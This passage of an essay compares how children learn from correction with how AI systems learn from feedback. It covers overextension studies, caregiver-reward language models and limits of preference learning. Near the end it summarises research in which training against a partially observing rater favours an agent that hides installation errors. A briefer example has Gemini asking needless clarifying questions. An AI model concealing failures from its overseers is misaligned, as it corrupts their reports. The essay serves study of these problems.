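and the probability of saying a word is its share of the total score. To understand a word, it compares only the objects in view and ignores frequency.

Suppose a strawberry has a similarity of 1 to the usual meaning of "strawberry" and 0.3 to that of "apple", and that children hear "apple" ten times as often. Then the model is three times as likely to call a strawberry "apple" as "strawberry". If someone asks it for a strawberry when both fruits are on the table, it picks the right one 77% of the time. (These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

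Ferreira Pinto and Xu tested the model on 236 overextensions from earlier studies. For each one, they removed the correct word from a vocabulary of about 300 nouns. The model's top five guesses included the word the child had used 55% of the time, compared with 12% for guesses based on frequency alone. The model also reproduced the pattern in an earlier laboratory study. It gave the right name for 68% of the nouns that children learn early and 30% of those they learn late, but when it had to pick the right object from three, including a similar one, it was correct 92% of the time for both groups. Children made more comprehension errors than the model did.

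Ferreira Pinto and Xu acknowledge as a limitation that the taxonomy and the word associations came from adults. But this makes it more striking that the model still calls strawberries apples, because it encodes roughly what an adult knows about how things are related. A learner can therefore overextend words without having childish concepts. This result doesn't show whether real children do so, and the answer probably varies from word to word. The boy who called a bracelet a clock may well have had an odd concept of clocks.

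A child who calls a strawberry an "apple" is much easier to correct if only the word is missing, because the child can learn "strawberry" without changing the concept of an apple. If the child really believes that strawberries are apples, the correction has to narrow that concept. Either child may say "strawberry" after being corrected, so what they call that one fruit can't show whether the correction changed a concept.

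The errors of AI systems are ambiguous in the same way. When Google DeepMind's Gemini started asking for clarification even about "What is 1+1?", it might have misclassified the question as unclear, or it might have classified it correctly and asked anyway. These two errors need different corrections, and having Gemini sort questions into clear and unclear would help to tell them apart.

### When the right name isn't enough

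None of the experiments on children's word meanings seems to have tested a plain "no" as a correction. The least informative correction they tested was telling the child the right name.

In *Inappropriate Word Usage in Young Children*, Chapman studied four children for ten months, starting when they were nine or ten months old. Visits were monthly at first and later twice a week. The experimenter watched for five words, "ball", "car", "dog", "hat" and "kitty". When a child used one of them for something similar but wrong, the experimenter accepted it, corrected it and gave the right name, or corrected it and explained. Explanations seemed to work best at getting children to adopt the right name, followed by corrections with the name alone, then acceptance.

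Chapman, Leonard and Mervis published a related paper in 1986. Ankowski and Sandhofer (2006), in *How Parent Corrections Affect Children's Label Acquisition*, cite it as evidence that corrections helped children stop overextending words like "ball" and "car". Gliga, Skolnick and colleagues, in *Corrective feedback in word learning*, add that corrections with an explanation worked best. The 1986 paper's method and words are so similar to those in Chapman's study that the two probably included some of the same children, so it would be unwise to count their findings as independent.

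*Role of adult input in young children's category evolution* (Mervis and Mervis, 1988), a longitudinal study of mothers and toddlers, compared three things that might end an overextension: hearing adults use the right word, being corrected, and seeing a demonstration of what makes the object the kind of thing it is. Demonstrations mattered most, and words alone did little at first. The study was a weak test of correction, however, because according to Ankowski and Sandhofer, the mothers seldom corrected a wrong name until the child had shown that they knew the right one.

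An experiment avoids that problem because the researcher decides which kind of help each child gets. Banigan and Mervis (1988), in the second part of *Role of adult input in young children's category evolution*, taught 56 two-year-olds new names for objects that the children had been calling something else. Every child heard the right name, and some also got a description of the features that mattered, a physical demonstration of them, or both. The researchers then tested whether the children understood and used the new name.

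Telling the children the correct name didn't correct their overextended words, even when the adult also described the object. Giving the name with a demonstration did, and adding a description to the demonstration worked best. Descriptions helped these children only when the adult also showed them what the words were about. Suppose a child calls a round candle "ball". Saying "That's a candle, it has a wick" doesn't help a child who doesn't know the word "wick". An adult who lights the candle shows the child which part matters and that a candle does something a ball can't.

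This is hard to reconcile with Chapman's result, because the children in that study were even younger and explanations seemed to help them. Chapman's explanations may have involved showing as well as telling. Gliga and colleagues give an example from research on parents, in which an adult corrects "car" to "truck" and adds "see it has a place to put things in". It would be natural to point at the back of the truck while saying this. Alternatively, months of repetition may have achieved what a short experiment couldn't.

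Giving the right name alone failed because "That's a cow" implies "that's not a dog" only to someone who assumes that a thing can't be both. Adults assume this about everyday names, though not about all words, since a dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. Banigan and Mervis found that their two-year-olds didn't yet assume it. For these children, the right name was evidence for the new word but not against the old one, so they could conclude that the cow had two names.

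#### Two objects and a new word

Gliga and colleagues ran a more recent test in which that gap in the child's assumptions should have mattered less. The experimenter showed each of 104 children, aged about two, a pair of unfamiliar objects, such as a honey dipper and an egg poacher, and asked for the "dax". Whichever object the child chose, she either confirmed the choice or put the object back, held up the other one and said "This is the dax" twice. Five minutes later she asked for the dax again.

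Children whose choice she had confirmed were right 71% of the time, while those she had corrected were right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The pattern was similar when the child had only watched another adult choose, with 66% right after a confirmation and 55% after a correction. Three quarters of the children had an older sibling with autism, but they did no worse after corrections than the other children.

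With only two objects on the table, the correction was hardly ambiguous. The children apparently failed because their memory of the first pairing competed with the second. So the logical gap between a correction and a concept isn't the only obstacle a child faces, and it might not be the main one. But the children heard the right pairing only twice, while parents have years to repeat a correction.

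In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, children without an autistic sibling did learn from corrections, but the object they had wrongly chosen was a familiar one. Gliga and colleagues suggest that remembering the familiar object's name helped these children reassign the new word. If so, the correction worked because the children already knew something that helped them interpret it.

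#### Verbal corrections at three

By the age of three, children can learn a good deal from verbal corrections. *Learning in context* reports experiments that taught three-year-olds new colour words using sentences that contrast one word with another. Children who heard their own wrong word corrected learned faster and learned more than those who heard other contrasts. *What constrains children's learning of novel shape terms?* reports the same advantage for shape words over five weeks of training, in which a child who said "square" might hear "This is concave, it is not square".

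Ankowski and Sandhofer describe similar research in which one comparison group heard sentences of the same form, but with an arbitrary word rejected. Rejecting the word the child had wrongly used worked better. This fits the mathematical results on correcting a learner's own guesses.

These studies differ in their tasks as well as the children's ages, so they don't establish that correction in words begins to work somewhere between two and three. Nobody has to demonstrate a colour, because the child can see it. From "not square", the child can also infer that "concave" describes a shape rather than a colour, material or use, so the contrast gives some of the information that a stated reason would.

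### Other reasons a word might narrow

These are mostly small studies from the 1980s. Chapman studied four children, and Banigan and Mervis had about 14 per method if they divided the children equally. It is plausible that demonstrations work better than bare names, especially since the observational study and the experiment agree on this, but the two share an author. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order of the other methods.

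Vocabulary growth could also explain much of the narrowing. As a child learns "cow", "horse" and "goat", fewer animals are left for "dog" to cover. In Ferreira Pinto and Xu's model, increasing how often "strawberry" appears in the input makes the model produce "apple" less often, even though its similarity measures stay the same. The children in Rescorla's study overextended 45% of their first 25 words, 35% of the next 25 and 20% of the last 25. This fits the explanation, although the later words also had less time to be overextended before the study ended.

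A concept can also narrow as examples accumulate, as the size principle predicts. *Logical word learning* describes a model that learns words for relatives. Within five examples of "uncle", it applies the word to everyone in the parents' generation. By 14 it has narrowed this to the men, and by about 33 its use looks like an adult's. Even then, several remaining rules would give wrong answers in a different family, and the model needs about 45 examples to settle on the right one.

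Neither explanation accounts for the differences between Banigan and Mervis's groups, because all the children were two and vocabulary growth should have affected them alike. But both cast doubt on the idea that children usually reach the adult meaning through correction. Chapman's experimenter responded to errors in a planned way, twice a week, whereas parents often accept a child's wrong word and even adopt it, according to Gliga and colleagues. The experiments show that a good correction can help children learn the adult meaning faster, but not that they need one to learn it.

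### What carries over to AI systems

Language models mostly don't share the two-year-olds' trouble with descriptions. The children knew few words, but a language model has been trained on thousands of uses of "wick" and "hooves", so written reasons can work in AI training. The likely exceptions are traits that people rarely write about, which developers may have to show with examples, much as an adult lights the candle to show a child what it does.

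The problem of two names is also less serious for AI systems. Preference training scores one answer above the other, so the rejected answer can't remain as good as before. Even training a language model only on the corrected answer makes the other answers less likely overall, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. This lowers the chance that the model will repeat the old answer to that prompt, but it doesn't show which other prompts the correction applies to.

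The memory failures are also not much evidence about AI, since a developer can repeat a correction as often as necessary. More importantly, children hear adults use the words properly all day, while a reward model trained only on comparisons has nothing quite like this positive evidence, apart from what it retains from pretraining. None of these studies isolates what corrections could achieve without such evidence.

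An experiment with artificial learners could separate these influences. Kordjamshidi and a colleague (2025) built a suitable framework in which a teacher model corrects a small neural network as it learns a miniature language. They test both what the network produces and which meanings it connects with words. To study overextension, researchers could teach several copies of a network the same invented words and let them develop the same errors. Each copy would then get the same number of corrections, but of a different kind: a plain "wrong", the right name, the name with a reason, or the name with contrasting examples that show which feature matters. One more copy would get an equal number of ordinary examples instead of corrections.

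The crucial test would measure naming and recognition separately, using objects on which the network had received no corrections. If feedback of only "wrong" improved naming but left recognition unchanged, it would have changed the network's choice of words but not its concepts. Repeating the experiment with networks that had never learned the words in the reasons would show whether reasons help only learners that already understand them, as the two-year-olds' results suggest.

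## Correction of grammar in children and in small language models

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon compared how parents replied to children's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Approval and disapproval didn't depend on the grammar, and parents were no more likely to misunderstand the ungrammatical sentences. They reacted mostly to whether the child was right about the facts. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) gives the example of a child who says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and an adult who answers "That's right."

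Many linguists concluded that children get no usable negative evidence about grammar, which is one of the assumptions behind Baker's paradox. Yet children stop making errors such as "he a girl", so either they notice subtler forms of correction or they learn without it. If correction does help, it may change what they know about English, or only which sentences they produce. Small language models can help researchers study these questions because they can be trained on real parents' replies.

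### Queries as weak evidence

For *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) recorded four mothers with their two-year-olds. Explicit corrections made up only about 3% of the mothers' replies, and they were at least as common after well-formed sentences as after ill-formed ones. But about a quarter of the replies were clarification questions, which were more common after ill-formed sentences. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk".

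A parent also asks "Hm?" after good sentences, so one query tells the child little. Suppose a parent queries 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. (These rates are illustrative.) A query then favours "ungrammatical" by 0.20/0.12, or about 1.7 to 1, and any other reply favours "grammatical" by 0.88/0.80, or 1.1 to 1. If a child says the same bad sentence ten times and gets the expected two queries, the odds that it is ungrammatical rise by a factor of only

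(0.20/0.12)² × (0.80/0.88)⁸ ≈ 1.3.

At this rate, a child who starts out undecided needs about 114 repetitions of the same sentence to be 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1).

Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, made this argument and put the minimum at 85 word-for-word repetitions. He also objected that no kind of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. Queries in particular should be rare when an error leaves the meaning clear. *Can Infinitival to Omissions and Provisions Be Primed?* suggests this is one reason some children spend months leaving out the "to" in sentences like "I want to go".

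A child can reach the required number of repetitions more easily by keeping track of a kind of error instead of a single sentence. Morgan and colleagues counted 2,077 places where a boy called Adam left out "a" or "the" in a year of recordings. If he had treated these as one mistake, the recordings alone would contain 18 times the 114 repetitions he needed. But to do that, he must already suspect that the queried sentences share a missing article. He can't learn this from the replies. Demetras and colleagues asked six adults who knew English to judge what had gone wrong before each query, and they couldn't reliably tell problems of grammar from problems of meaning.

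So even weak feedback can add up, but only if the learner considers a short list of possible errors. This is the first view, with the added difficulty that the feedback is unreliable.

### Reformulations

Parents also restate what the child meant in the correct form. A child says "mouses", and the parent replies "Yes, those are mice!" *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) argues that these replies, called reformulations, work as corrections. The two utterances mean the same thing but differ in form, so the child can infer that the parent's form is the right one. Unlike "Hm?", a reformulation also shows where the error is.

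Matthew Saxton's contrast theory explains why the timing should matter. A child who hears "mice" at a random moment can conclude that "mice" is a word and go on saying "mouses" as well. When "mice" comes straight after the child's own "mouses", the two forms compete directly, and the child has a reason to drop one of them. Saxton tested this with invented irregular verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Children learned the past tense much better when the experimenter responded to their errors with the correct form than when the experimenter provided it beforehand.

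Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022), in *Of mouses and mans*, criticize both sets of evidence. Chouinard and Clark studied only five children, and the children in Saxton's experiments knew they were there to learn new words, unlike children in most conversations with a parent.

Waller and colleagues therefore searched a large collection of recordings for irregular plurals and found 2,394 uses by 223 children. Parents reformulated 27.3% of the wrong plurals and none of the correct ones, which makes a reformulation far more informative than a query. If parents never reformulate correct plurals, a single reformulation is enough to show that a plural is wrong, and a child who keeps making the error will on average get one by the fourth attempt.

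The children didn't seem to take advantage of this. Right after a reformulation, they were twice as likely to repeat their error as to adopt the parent's form. Waller and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 60 three- and four-year-olds each, using familiar words in a game. They compared repetition, in which the child said the plural after the experimenter, with reformulation, in which the child tried first and then heard the correct form. In the first experiment, each child got only one method. Only the children who repeated after the experimenter improved reliably, though the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. In the second, which had simpler rules, every child got repetition for some words and reformulation for others. They improved with both methods, but reformulation was still no better than repetition. Waller and colleagues suspect that saying the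 wrong form strengthens it, so the correction at best offsets that effect. The sessions were short, however, whereas parents reformulate their children's errors over years.

Reformulations are also less clear for whole sentences than for plurals. Morgan and colleagues point out that a parent may answer "He turned the light on" with "Yes, he turned on the light", although both are correct. A child who took every rewording as a correction would stop using some correct sentences. In recordings of three children, they found that the more often parents reworded an error, the lower the share of correct forms in the children's later speech. One would expect the opposite if rewording worked well as a correction, but the finding doesn't prove that rewording does harm, since parents may reword more when a child is struggling.

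Even where reformulations do help, it may be because they are positive examples of exactly what the learner is getting wrong, rather than because they are corrections. *Effects of Meaning-Preserving Corrections on Language Learning* (Angluin and Becerra-Bonache, 2011) simulated a learner that describes coloured shapes in simplified versions of ten languages. When it made a mistake, the teacher sometimes replied with a correct description that meant the same thing. The learner could recognize these replies as corrections, but it handled them like any other sentence. In several cases it still needed significantly fewer exchanges than a learner whose teacher never corrected it.

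### Errors that fade without correction

Linguists call errors like "comed" and "mouses" overregularization, because the child applies the regular rule to an irregular word. These errors are rarer than their fame suggests. In *Overregularization in language acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) examined 11,521 irregular past tense forms from 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%. Children usually used the correct forms for a long time before making their first error, even though the errors look like the result of learning too broad a rule that someone needs to narrow.

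They conclude that there is no faulty rule to unlearn. In their account, a child who remembers "came" uses it, and this blocks the regular rule. If memory fails for a moment, the rule applies and the child says "comed". This fits their finding that children make fewer errors with the verbs their parents use more often. On this account, the child is like the one who knows what a strawberry is but calls it an "apple", and needs a stronger memory of "came", which more positive evidence can supply.

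Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) tested whether children who say the wrong plural know the right one in *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*. They asked twelve children, about four years old, to name pictures of things such as mice, geese and feet. Only 20% of the answers were correct plurals, and 51% were overregularized. But when one puppet said "mice" and another said "mouses", the children picked the correct puppet 66% of the time. They matched the correct plurals to the right pictures 81% of the time.

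This shows a gap between what children say and what they understand, but it is weaker evidence that they know "mouses" is wrong. For words a child had just overregularized, the probability of picking the correct puppet was only 45%, about the same as guessing. Understanding "mice" doesn't show that a child rejects "mouses" either, since a child who accepts both forms would also understand "mice".

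Ramscar and Yarlett then had older children name the same kinds of pictures repeatedly. The experimenter praised every answer, right or wrong. Ten children did this four times over nine days, and their average rose from 3.3 correct irregular plurals out of six to 3.9. Because these children might have heard the right forms at home between sessions, another 30 completed all four rounds in a single 20-minute session. Their average rose from 2.5 to 2.8. That gain is significant only on a one-sided test, so the second result is less secure than the first.

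Practice made some children worse, which is harder to explain as a general warm-up effect. Those who began with hardly any correct irregular plurals produced even fewer by the end. Ramscar and Yarlett had predicted this from a model of memory in which each use of a word strengthens the link between its meaning and its sound. If the link has strength a, between 0 and 1, one use adds

Δa = η(1 − a)(1 + sA),

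where η is the speed of learning, A is the combined strength of other words with the same ending, and s is how much those words help. Regular plurals help one another, so the "-s" ending becomes strong early and drowns out "mice". But the factor (1 − a) slows growth as a link nears full strength, which lets "mice" catch up. Practice therefore favours "mouses" in beginners and "mice" in children who are further along.

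In a final experiment, children only looked at pictures and said yes or no when asked if they had seen such things before. Six-year-olds then produced better plurals, and four-year-olds produced worse ones.

These experiments show that a child's output can improve when nobody corrects it, so a study that credits correction with an improvement needs a comparison group that gets the same practice without correction. They don't show that anyone can learn an irregular plural without input, because the children must have heard "mice" somewhere.

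### Rewards learned from parents' replies

Such a comparison is difficult with children, who get every kind of reply from the same parents for years. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, made it with small language models. They first trained models on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children, leaving out the children's own speech. Then they used recorded conversations to train reward models, each of which learned to predict one aspect of an adult's reply from the child's sentence. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language models to produce sentences that the reward models scored highly. AI companies use human preferences in the same way, but the parents in these recordings did not know they were providing ratings.

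The study covered four kinds of feedback:

- Communicative feedback is whether the adult acknowledges the sentence ("okay") or asks for clarification ("huh?").
- Structural alignment is how far the adult reuses the child's sentence structure, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too".
- Semantic contingency is how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said.
- Affective feedback is how warm or approving the reply is.

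An automatic classifier then judged whether the sentences each model produced were grammatical. These are the estimated changes compared with models that had no such rewards, in percentage points:

| Reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

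Among the types of communicative feedback, clarification requests had clear effects of +5.0 and +3.1 points, while the effect of acknowledgments could have been due to chance. Results from models first trained on only 100,000 words were too erratic to interpret.

Adults speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's structure when it is grammatical. Marcus had dismissed a similar pattern in parents' exact repetitions as an artifact of the parents' own grammatical speech. The result for structural alignment suggests that a learner can learn something from a pattern even if it is a by-product of how adults talk.

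#### Why on-topic replies did harm

Liu and colleagues had expected semantic contingency to help because they assumed that adults stay on topic when they understand the child. They suggest that reformulations may be why it didn't. A parent who corrects a child's sentence keeps its meaning, so the reply stays very close to the topic. The reward model may therefore have learned that ungrammatical sentences get on-topic replies, and rewarded them.

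Structural alignment, which compares pairs of neighbouring word types, would be less affected by this. Suppose a child says "he a lion" and the parent answers "he is a lion". The meaning is nearly identical, so semantic contingency is high. The child's sentence has two pairs (pronoun–article and article–noun), the parent's has three, and they share only one, so the structural alignment score is 1/3. If the child had said "he is a lion" and got the same reply, structural alignment would have been 1, while semantic contingency would have been almost the same as before.

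Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They could do so by removing reformulations from the conversations and retraining the reward model. If the explanation is right, the harm should shrink or disappear.

The same thing could happen to an AI company that used people's ordinary replies as feedback. People may write back at length to fix a nearly correct answer but leave after a correct one. Rewarding the system when users send detailed, on-topic replies would then favour answers that need fixing.

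Affective feedback did less damage, and it also led the models to produce longer sentences. Longer sentences give more chances for mistakes, but the analysis adjusted for length, so length can't fully explain the damage. Brown and Hanlon's finding provides another possible explanation, since parents who approve of what a child means will often approve of a badly formed sentence.

### Better grammar or safer sentences

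Liu and colleagues also gave the models two standard tests, BLiMP and Zorro, which pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. None of the four rewards reliably improved these scores. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, had found the same pattern with clarification requests alone. Their models produced more grammatical sentences after the extra training but did no better on the tests.

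It may seem odd that the two results can differ, because a language model uses the same probabilities to produce sentences as to compare them. But it can produce fewer errors by choosing easier sentences. Suppose half of a model's output is simple statements, 95% of them grammatical, and the other half is questions, 50% of them grammatical. Overall, 72.5% of its output is grammatical. If training shifts the mix to 80% statements and 20% questions, the total rises to 86%, although the model is no better at either. (The numbers are invented.)

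There are hints of this in the models' output. Liu and colleagues give four grammatical examples for structural alignment, "so that is a duck", "he is a turtle", "you are a good boy" and "i am a monkey", which all follow one pattern. Four examples prove little, but a model that fell back on this pattern would score well without having learned anything new about English. It would resemble the language generators in the work after Gold, which can produce valid sentences in a language without being able to tell which sentences fall outside it.

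The tests may also have missed real learning. According to Fourtassi, at least 40% of children's errors leave out a required word, and BLiMP and Zorro don't focus on such errors. Reinforcement learning acts only on sentences the model produces, so it would mostly fix the errors the model makes, while the tests largely cover others. Liu and colleagues raised the test scores with an idealized reward that directly targeted grammar. However, they had trained that reward model on labelled sentences from the tests, so this shows only that the procedure can work when the feedback targets the grammar being tested.

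#### Preference training as feedback on language

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, argue that preference training gives large language models an idealized version of the feedback children get in conversation. They tested two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, one with preference training and one without, on choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The dog with the cats". People often get the verb wrong when a plural noun comes just before it.

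Across nine sentence types, the scores of the model without preference training were almost uncorrelated with people's scores (−0.04), while the preference-trained model's scores had a correlation of 0.86. The match was closer partly because the preference-trained model made mistakes that people also make. On phrases like "The dog with the cats", its accuracy was 28%, compared with 97% for the other model.

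Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that such errors were already in the text the model had learned from, and that preference training made them more likely to come out rather than teaching the model a new grammar. If so, the training changed the model's output but not its knowledge. But the evidence is preliminary. OpenAI's two models may have differed in other ways, and raters who compare whole answers probably weren't judging verb agreement.

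### A test that could tell them apart

To test whether correction changes a model's grammatical ability, researchers would need to keep it from switching to easier sentences. They could begin with its own errors, such as dropping the subject in "Need some milk". Before and after training, they would measure how strongly it prefers sentences with a subject over the same sentences without one, using verbs that never appeared in the sentences it was rewarded for. They would also give it the openings of sentences it tends to get wrong and have it complete them. If its free output improved but its results on these two tests didn't, the training would only have changed which sentences it produces. Improvement on all three, including with the new verbs, would mean it had learned something more general. The researchers should also train another copy of the model on the same number of extra correct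 sentences instead of rewards, to show whether the feedback adds anything to positive evidence.

With children, invented words would serve the same purpose. An experimenter could teach several irregular verbs that follow one pattern, correct the child's errors on half of them, and test the other half. The child would both use the verbs and choose between puppets who say them, since Ramscar and Yarlett's results show that the forms children say can differ from the forms they choose. A second group would need to get the same practice and hear the correct forms equally often, but without being corrected.

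Even a positive result wouldn't show that people usually learn grammar from being corrected. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* points out that adults reject "The funny clown tammed Lisa" after learning that "tam" means to laugh in a particular way. They can't have made that mistake before, so nobody can have corrected it.

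## What preference comparisons reveal about the goal behind them

In the grammar experiments, a reward model that learned from how closely parents stayed on topic ended up rewarding bad sentences. More recordings might not have helped, since the parents' replies may have been the wrong kind of evidence. For preference comparisons, researchers can study mathematically whether more data would help. They assume unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, then work out what a learner still wouldn't know. Real developers have far fewer comparisons, which adds another problem, because a reward model that is nearly always right can still produce a policy that falls far short of the goal.

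### Turning choices into scores

Suppose each answer to a prompt has a score r for how much raters value it. Raters sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer, but less often when the gap is wide. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

As the last expression shows, only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores −1, raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. A learner can also calculate the difference from the raters' preferences. If they prefer A to B with probability p, the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 73% implies a difference of about 1.

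Adding 100 to every score gives the answers scores of 102, 101 and 99. The differences stay the same, and so do all three percentages. No number of comparisons could show which set of scores is right.

This is harmless if the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, because A is best either way. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a company has a person check every answer that scores below 0. Comparisons between answers to one prompt can't show whether C's score is −1 or 99, so whether anyone checks C depends on where zero happens to fall on the reward model's scale for that prompt.

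### Which gaps in knowledge matter

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this kind of ambiguity in general. A reward function, which assigns the scores, is partially identifiable if other reward functions fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. The feedback is still good enough for a given use if all the reward functions that fit it lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

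They consider an agent that acts in steps and earns a reward at each one, while people compare stretches of its behaviour. This is what unlimited feedback of several kinds would leave open:

| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley–Terry errors | Shaping, and rewards for steps that no run reaches |
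| Comparisons of whole runs, without errors | Shaping, unreached steps, the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole runs | Shaping, unreached steps and scale |

Shaping adds bonuses and penalties along the way that change the total reward for every run by the same amount. It affects when the agent earns its reward, but not which run is best. Changing the scale, such as by doubling every reward, doesn't change the best policy either. For an agent that stays in the same environment, only the error-free comparisons of runs can leave the best policy uncertain.

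Raters who never make mistakes teach the learner less than raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. An error-free choice shows only which of two runs is better, whereas the rate of Bradley–Terry errors also shows how much better it is.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on people making errors in exactly the way the formula describes. It is doubtful that they do. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo, the formula gives the typo a weight of ln(99), or 4.6. If only 60% prefer an answer without a subtle falsehood, because the others miss it, the falsehood gets a weight of 0.4. The typo then counts eleven times as much as the falsehood only because it is easier to spot. Similarly, in Xing's reanalysis of the tilted bars, people's choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference.

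Rewards learned in one environment, such as a simulator, can also be wrong in another. Skalse and colleagues proved that rewards learned from demonstrations can be essentially arbitrary wherever an action has different effects in the two environments. Comparisons of behaviour leave less ambiguity, but they still don't determine the value of anything that couldn't happen during training. The learner's inductive bias then determines what value it assigns.

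### Gambles, short clips and early endings

People usually compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and developers assume the person prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show that under this assumption, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy.

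One of their examples is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. But with either prize, raters who compare outcomes without error prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their choices can't show which action is better.

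The problem can arise without chance. Suppose an agent can quit for a penalty of 1 or take a longer route of two steps. The longer route is better if each step has a penalty of 0.4, and quitting is better if each has a penalty of 0.6. Error-free raters who see one step at a time will give the same answers in both cases, because they will always prefer a step of the longer route to quitting.

If the raters' errors follow the formula, they would solve both of those problems, but they don't help when tasks can end early. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the agent now gains a point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. The constant is harmless only if all runs from a given point have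 the same length. Knox and colleagues found that ignoring this problem made agents perform catastrophically in simple grid worlds.

This is consistent with the result that comparisons of any stretches of behaviour determine the rewards. In that setting, a rater can compare one step with no step at all, which would reveal the constant.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by its partial return. In one of their illustrations, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because the scrape is penalized, but most people would presumably prefer the other clip. The researchers proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the best policies, even if raters make no errors.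 In a delivery game, the regret model also predicted real people's preferences better than the partial return model and tended to produce better policies. Its main weakness is that it assumes raters can recognize good decisions, which is hard to justify for tasks that the agent does better than they could.

### Outcomes that look the same to the rater

Raters may also see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the average value of the possibilities.

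Their smallest example has three actions, a, b and c. The rater can recognize b but can't tell a from c. Suppose, using invented values, that a is worth 0, b is worth 5 and c is worth 8. If the rater thinks an action that looks like a or c is equally likely to be either, it will look worth 4.

Unlimited comparisons then show that whatever produced the ambiguous evidence is worth 1 less than b on average. If b is worth 5, a learner that knows exactly what the rater saw and believed can conclude that a and c average 4. The true values, 0 for a and 8 for c, fit this, but so do 8 for a and 0 for c. A learner that settles on the second pair will choose a, which is actually the worst action. More comparisons can't correct this error, because the rater would make the same choices under either pair of values.

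A learner that wrongly assumed the rater saw everything would score a and c at 4 each and choose b. So a more accurate model of the rater can lead to a worse choice if the learner has no good way to pick among the remaining reward functions. Lang and colleagues give another example.

But ignoring what raters can't see is also risky. In another of their examples, an agent installs some drivers and may then try to install a second piece of software. In one version, the attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11, a visible failure is worth −4, and a failure whose error message the agent has discarded is worth −5. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. A rater who considers these equally likely would value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and so prefer it to a visible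 failure.

Trying the installation and hiding any error therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, and trying it openly (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. Training on these comparisons would favour the policy that hides errors, although its true value is only 3, unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Too much suspicion is also a problem, because an agent may then take unnecessary actions just to prove that it has nothing to hide.

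Telling the learner what the rater believed didn't solve the problem in this case, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. In three other simulated cases, the learner found the best policy only when it had this information, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

### Raters who want different things

Sometimes raters know something that the reward model doesn't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

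When developers pool such comparisons, the reward model has to give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, these scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

Suppose half the raters rank four replies to a poor essay in the order blunt, tactful, vague, flattering, and the other half rank them flattering, tactful, vague, blunt. The tactful reply always beats the vague one and beats each of the others half the time, so its average win rate, or Borda count, is 67%. The blunt and flattering replies get 50% each, and the vague reply gets 33%. The reward model therefore ranks the replies in that order, though no rater does. A policy trained on this ranking would write tactful replies, which were no rater's first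 choice.

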